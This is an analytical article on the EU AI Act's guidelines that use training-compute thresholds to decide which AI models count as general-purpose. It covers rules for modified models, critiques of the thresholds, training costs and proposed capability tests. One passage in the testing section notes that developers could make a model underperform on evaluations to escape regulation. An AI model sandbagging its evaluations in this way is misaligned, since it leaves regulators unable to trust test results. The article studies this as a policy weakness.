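A modifier that exceeds the limit takes on reduced duties. Suppose the medical company trains on 6 trillion tokens. It has to document its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only those tokens. It also needs a representative if it is outside the EU. The duties are not reduced if the original model has systemic risk. The Commission then presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier has to notify the Commission and carry out the full systemic-risk duties.

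The draft guidelines set fixed compute limits for modifications instead of relative ones, at about 3 × 10^21 FLOP for most models and 3 × 10^24 for those with systemic risk. They also covered a case that the final text omits. If a company adds 2 × 10^24 FLOP to a model trained with 9 × 10^24, the total passes 10^25, but the addition is less than a third of the original. Under the draft, a company that knew the original figure would have become the provider of a model with systemic risk, because nobody had yet assessed that model for systemic risk. Under the final criterion, it does not become a provider unless the Commission concludes that the modification was significant even though it fell below a third. The Commission expects few modifications to reach a third at present.

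The rule also covers only changes to models that are already general-purpose. The 7-billion-parameter model from the compute examples, at 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP, may not be general-purpose. If another company trains it on a further 0.5 trillion tokens, that adds 2.1 × 10^22 FLOP, a quarter of the original compute. If the original model was general-purpose despite its low compute, the second company is under the limit and is not a provider. If the original was not general-purpose, the second company has to assess the modified model from scratch. The guidelines do not specify whether the first company's compute then counts towards 10^23. Including it is the cautious approach, because the modified model still depends on the parameters that compute produced. The total is then 1.05 × 10^23 FLOP.

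## Is the criterion too crude, and does it catch too many models?

The 10^23 FLOP threshold is ten times the 10^22 FLOP that the AI Office proposed in April 2025. For that draft, the Office estimated the training compute of four models with between 1 billion and 3.8 billion parameters, because recital 98 mentions models with at least a billion. Two were language models with about a billion parameters, trained with about 3 × 10^21 and 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and the proposed threshold lies between them. The other two were a larger language model at 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP and a billion-parameter image generator at 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP.

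For the final guidelines, the European Commission dropped the two lowest figures. Non-commercial groups had trained those models purely for research, and the Commission considered the models unrepresentative of those the Act should cover. It kept the other two figures and added six, so the eight models in the annex range from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The image generator's estimate fell to about 10^23 only because the Commission assumed 50% utilisation instead of 56%.

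Seven of the eight models are at or above 10^23 FLOP, so the number summarizes the list fairly. The choice of models is easier to question. Research models are poor evidence of what companies typically spend, but recital 98 is about what a model can do, which doesn't depend on who trained it. One of the dropped models had 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 3 trillion tokens, which could well count as "a large amount of data". A model with exactly a billion parameters needs about 17 trillion tokens to reach 10^23 FLOP, compared with 1.7 trillion under the draft. The Commission in effect raised the amount of data that counts as "large" tenfold, based on what was typical in 2025.

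The criterion also fits recital 98 loosely when applied to individual models. Model A in the annex has 3.8 billion parameters and falls below the threshold. Model C has only 600 million but is above it, at 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP, because its developer trained it on 36 trillion tokens, or 60,000 per parameter, compared with fewer than 900 for Model A. A small model gains less and less from each extra trillion tokens, so Model C's higher compute is weak evidence that it is the more capable of the two. Yet a developer who applied the criterion mechanically would conclude that Model C is general-purpose and Model A is not, which is hard to defend. However, under the recital, parameter count is only one way of judging generality, and the Commission uses these models to show typical compute, not to classify them.

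The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, but considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now.

### Narrow models above the threshold

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, Microsoft's response to the April draft, accepts compute as a temporary measure but warns that a threshold could bring in "an overly broad set of models". The German parliament's lobby register attributes the paper to Microsoft's German subsidiary, which sent it to the economy ministry on 23 June 2025 (Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz*, 2025). Microsoft was objecting to a threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so the later increase to 10^23 partly addresses its concern.

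Calling the criterion "overly broad" could mean that it catches narrow models, such as speech transcribers, or that it catches models that are general but small and weak, and these two complaints need different answers.

A model above the threshold does not count as general-purpose if it cannot competently perform a wide range of tasks, so the complaint that the criterion catches narrow models is much weaker than it would be against a strict cut-off. The EU's own publicity has not always made this difference clear. An announcement reposted by PubAffairs Bruxelles as *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* described general-purpose models as "defined as" those above 10^23 FLOP that can generate language.

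The Commission has not said how many tasks make a "wide range" or how well a model must perform them, so the developer of a borderline model has to argue that the exception applies without knowing what standard the model must meet. In *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality* (2025), Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche argue that simple proxies lead companies and regulators to focus on whether a model meets the compute threshold instead of whether it has the characteristics that matter, and that some companies may try to manipulate the number. The paper was published by the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members include regulators, universities and companies. Amazon and Microsoft were among the members that supported the project, though CERRE states that they bear no responsibility for the contents.

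Meyers and his co-authors also object that a compute threshold violates technological neutrality, the principle that a law should regulate what a technology does without favouring one way of building it. In their view, the threshold reduces a judgement about a model's qualities to a single technical measurement. They acknowledge that exceeding 10^23 FLOP does not by itself make a model general-purpose. The legal definition remains the final test, so the objection has more force against the 10^25 threshold, which creates a legal presumption.

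### Small and weak models above the threshold

The exception is less help to the developer of a small chatbot that can be used for many tasks but does most of them badly, because the chatbot is not narrow in the way a transcription model is. The developer could argue that it does not perform its tasks "competently", but the Commission gives no standard for competence in a general language model.

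The threshold is low partly because of the Act itself. Recital 98 mentions a billion parameters, which is small for a language model, so the Commission would have had trouble reconciling the recital with a threshold high enough to exclude all weak models.

The Commission also argues that the consequences are mild. A provider below the systemic-risk tier mainly has to write documents, and fewer of them if the model is open-source. However, the duties are the same for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP as for one trained with 9 × 10^24, so they take up a larger share of a small developer's budget. Small providers that charge for access do not get the open-source relief.

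When the guidelines came out in July 2025, the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10^23 FLOP and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack. The total is higher now, because a count of all models ever trained above a fixed threshold can only rise.

These counts overstate how many models create duties for their providers. Some of the models may be too narrow to count as general-purpose or may be unavailable in the EU, and several versions from one large training run count as a single model. The AI Office's workload is smaller still, since it does not have to assess each model.

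### What it costs to reach 10^23 FLOP

An H100 chip running at 50% utilisation performs about 4.9 × 10^14 operations per second. At that speed, it would take roughly 202 million seconds, or about 56,000 GPU-hours, to perform 10^23 operations. A cluster of 64 chips could do this in 37 days.

Each dollar of a chip's hourly rental price therefore adds about $56,000 to the bill. At an assumed price of $2 to $4 an hour, the final training run would cost between $112,000 and $225,000, not counting staff, data and failed experiments. The cost also depends heavily on utilisation, for which Erben and colleagues give a typical range of 20% to 60% for language models. At 20%, the same run would take about 140,000 GPU-hours.

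Erben and colleagues list cost among the advantages of compute thresholds, because a high threshold directs regulation towards the developers with the most resources. That argument works at 10^25 FLOP, where the same calculation gives a hundred times the cost, but not at 10^23, which a start-up or a well-funded university group could afford. The draft threshold of 10^22 would have covered much smaller projects, since a single server with eight H100s could have passed it in about a month. Raising it to 10^23 spared many of these, but the criterion still covers developers who are far from the frontier.

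### Capable models below the threshold

A fixed threshold can also miss models it should catch, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, for example through better data and more efficient architectures. Microsoft, which also complained about the criterion's breadth, warned that a compute threshold could overlook large performance gains from relatively little compute.

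Ho and colleagues (2024), cited by Erben and colleagues, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that rate had continued, matching a model trained with 10^23 FLOP in July 2025 would now take about a quarter as much compute. The estimate is old and measures how well models predict text, not the range of tasks they can perform. But even a much slower rate would matter over the life of a regulation.

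Distillation widens the gap, because the compute counted for a small model excludes the training of the large model it learned from. Meyers and colleagues cite the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of what distillation can achieve, and note that many popular models now come in several sizes made this way. They recommend that the AI Office reconsider compute thresholds at both levels.

Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to find the 10 to 20 most advanced models, because tracking a fixed level of capability gets harder as efficiency improves. They were writing about the 10^25 threshold, which they would raise, and did not assess 10^23. But their advice against using compute to track a fixed level of capability also raises a problem for the lower figure, because generality is a fixed level that does not rise as the most advanced models improve.

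They also find that compute predicts average performance across many tasks better than it predicts performance on any single task. This is more favourable to the criterion, because an average is closer to what "general" means. However, they find that the link between compute and capability has weakened as developers put more effort into the stages after initial training.

The Commission again answers with an exception, this time to include general models below the threshold. This closes the gap in law, but the developer has little reason to come forward and no duty to notify the AI Office of a model at this level. The Office would probably have to learn about the model from a complaint, a whistleblower or its own market monitoring.

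Updating the threshold may not solve the problem either. The Commission based it on the typical compute used to train models, which rises when developers train small models on more text. Recalculating it the same way could therefore raise the threshold even as general models come to need less compute to train. To account for efficiency gains, the Commission would have to base the threshold on what models can do at each level of compute.

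### Testing capability directly

The obvious alternative is to measure generality itself. In the April 2025 draft, the AI Office accepted that benchmarks could help in some cases but judged them "still too immature" as a basis for reliable criteria. Microsoft considers capability evaluations the best measure but agreed that benchmarks alone could not provide legal certainty. Models quickly reach the top scores, new benchmarks replace old ones, and there is no standard approach.

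*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) contains the most developed proposal for this part of the Act. It is one of six expert studies that the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, released in October 2025 (AI Watch, 2025). The experts worked with the AI Office between September 2024 and June 2025, so the Commission chose compute as its criterion while this work was under way.

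Burden and colleagues start from 14 cognitive abilities and select the four they consider most relevant to generality:

- finding relevant information (attention and search)
- understanding and expressing ideas
- learning and forming abstractions
- quantitative and logical reasoning

They then use Annotated Demand Levels (ADeLe), which rates each test question by how much of each ability it requires. A language model assigns the ratings using detailed written rubrics, and human reviewers have checked the results. According to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), the first version contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks, each rated on 18 scales.

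To score a model on reasoning, for example, evaluators group the questions by how much reasoning they demand. At each level they discard questions that demand more of some other ability, so a failure probably reflects weak reasoning. The score is the level at which the model answers half the questions correctly. A regulator could average the scores across abilities, or require a pass in a certain number of them. This method is more informative than a plain average of benchmark results, which mixes easy and hard tests.

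Burden and colleagues applied the method to 15 language models. The table shows the average scores of eight of them and whether each would pass at two possible thresholds.

| Model | Average score | Passes at 3.0 | Passes at 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 1.61 | No | No |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2.30 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 1.5 billion | 2.85 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 7 billion | 3.68 | Yes | No |
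| Llama 3.1, 405 billion | 3.73 | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o | 3.90 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled, 14 billion | 4.13 | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI o1 | 5.33 | Yes | Yes |

The results support both complaints about compute. The smallest Llama model has the same size and published training time as Model H in the Commission's annex, which is at more than six times the 10^23 threshold. Yet the Llama model scores far below either pass mark. A distilled model with 7 billion parameters scores nearly as high as one with 405 billion. This shows that size alone predicts capability poorly, but not that the distilled model used less than 10^23 FLOP.

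The same table shows how hard it would be to choose a pass mark. Burden and colleagues warn that a mark between 3.0 and 3.5 risks including too many models, and suggest that 4.0 fits an intuitive idea of "general-purpose". But Llama 3.1 405B fails at 4.0, even though Erben and colleagues put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, nearly four times the systemic-risk threshold. Burden and colleagues describe GPT-4o as passing at 4.0, although their own average for it is 3.90. GPT-3.5 Turbo would fail even at 3.0, although it powered early versions of ChatGPT, whose success led legislators to add rules for general-purpose models.

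Burden and colleagues deliberately leave the choice of pass mark to the authorities. They would like to tie the scale to human performance, so that about one person in a thousand could answer a level 3 question. Confirming directly that a question is at level 5 would take around 100,000 participants, so they propose extrapolating from easier questions.

The tests also have practical problems. Developers can run them only after training, and the results depend on which tools the model is allowed to use. Test questions can leak into training data and inflate the scores. A developer hoping to avoid regulation has an incentive to make the model underperform on purpose, so someone independent would have to supervise the tests. The current questions are all text, while the Commission's criterion also covers image and video generators.

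Microsoft suggested offering capability tests as an optional alternative to the compute threshold. The developer of a weak model above 10^23 FLOP could then use a low score to show that the model is not general-purpose. The option would do little to catch capable models below the threshold, because their developers would have no reason to run the tests. The final guidelines do not include it, but the Commission has said it will keep looking for other criteria that smaller developers could apply relatively easily.
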